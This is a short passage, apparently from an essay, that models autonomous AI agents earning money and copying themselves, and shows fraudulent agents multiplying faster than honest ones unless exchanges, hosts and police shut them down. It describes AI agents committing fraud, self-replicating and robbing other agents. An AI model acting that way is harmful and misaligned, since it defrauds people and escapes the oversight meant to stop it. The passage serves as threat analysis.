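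Suppose a fraudulent agent nets $60 a day, enough to copy itself after ten days and withstand a drain rate of 6.9 percent a day. At a drain rate of 5 percent, the number of honest agents earning $20 a day would fall by more than half each month, while the number of fraudulent agents would grow by 21 percent every ten days. If exchanges, hosts and police responded to the crimes by shutting down another 3 percent of the fraudulent agents a day, their number would instead shrink by about 10 percent every ten days. With weaker enforcement, the agents that multiplied faster than theft removed them would mostly be criminal, and some would be robbing the honest ones.
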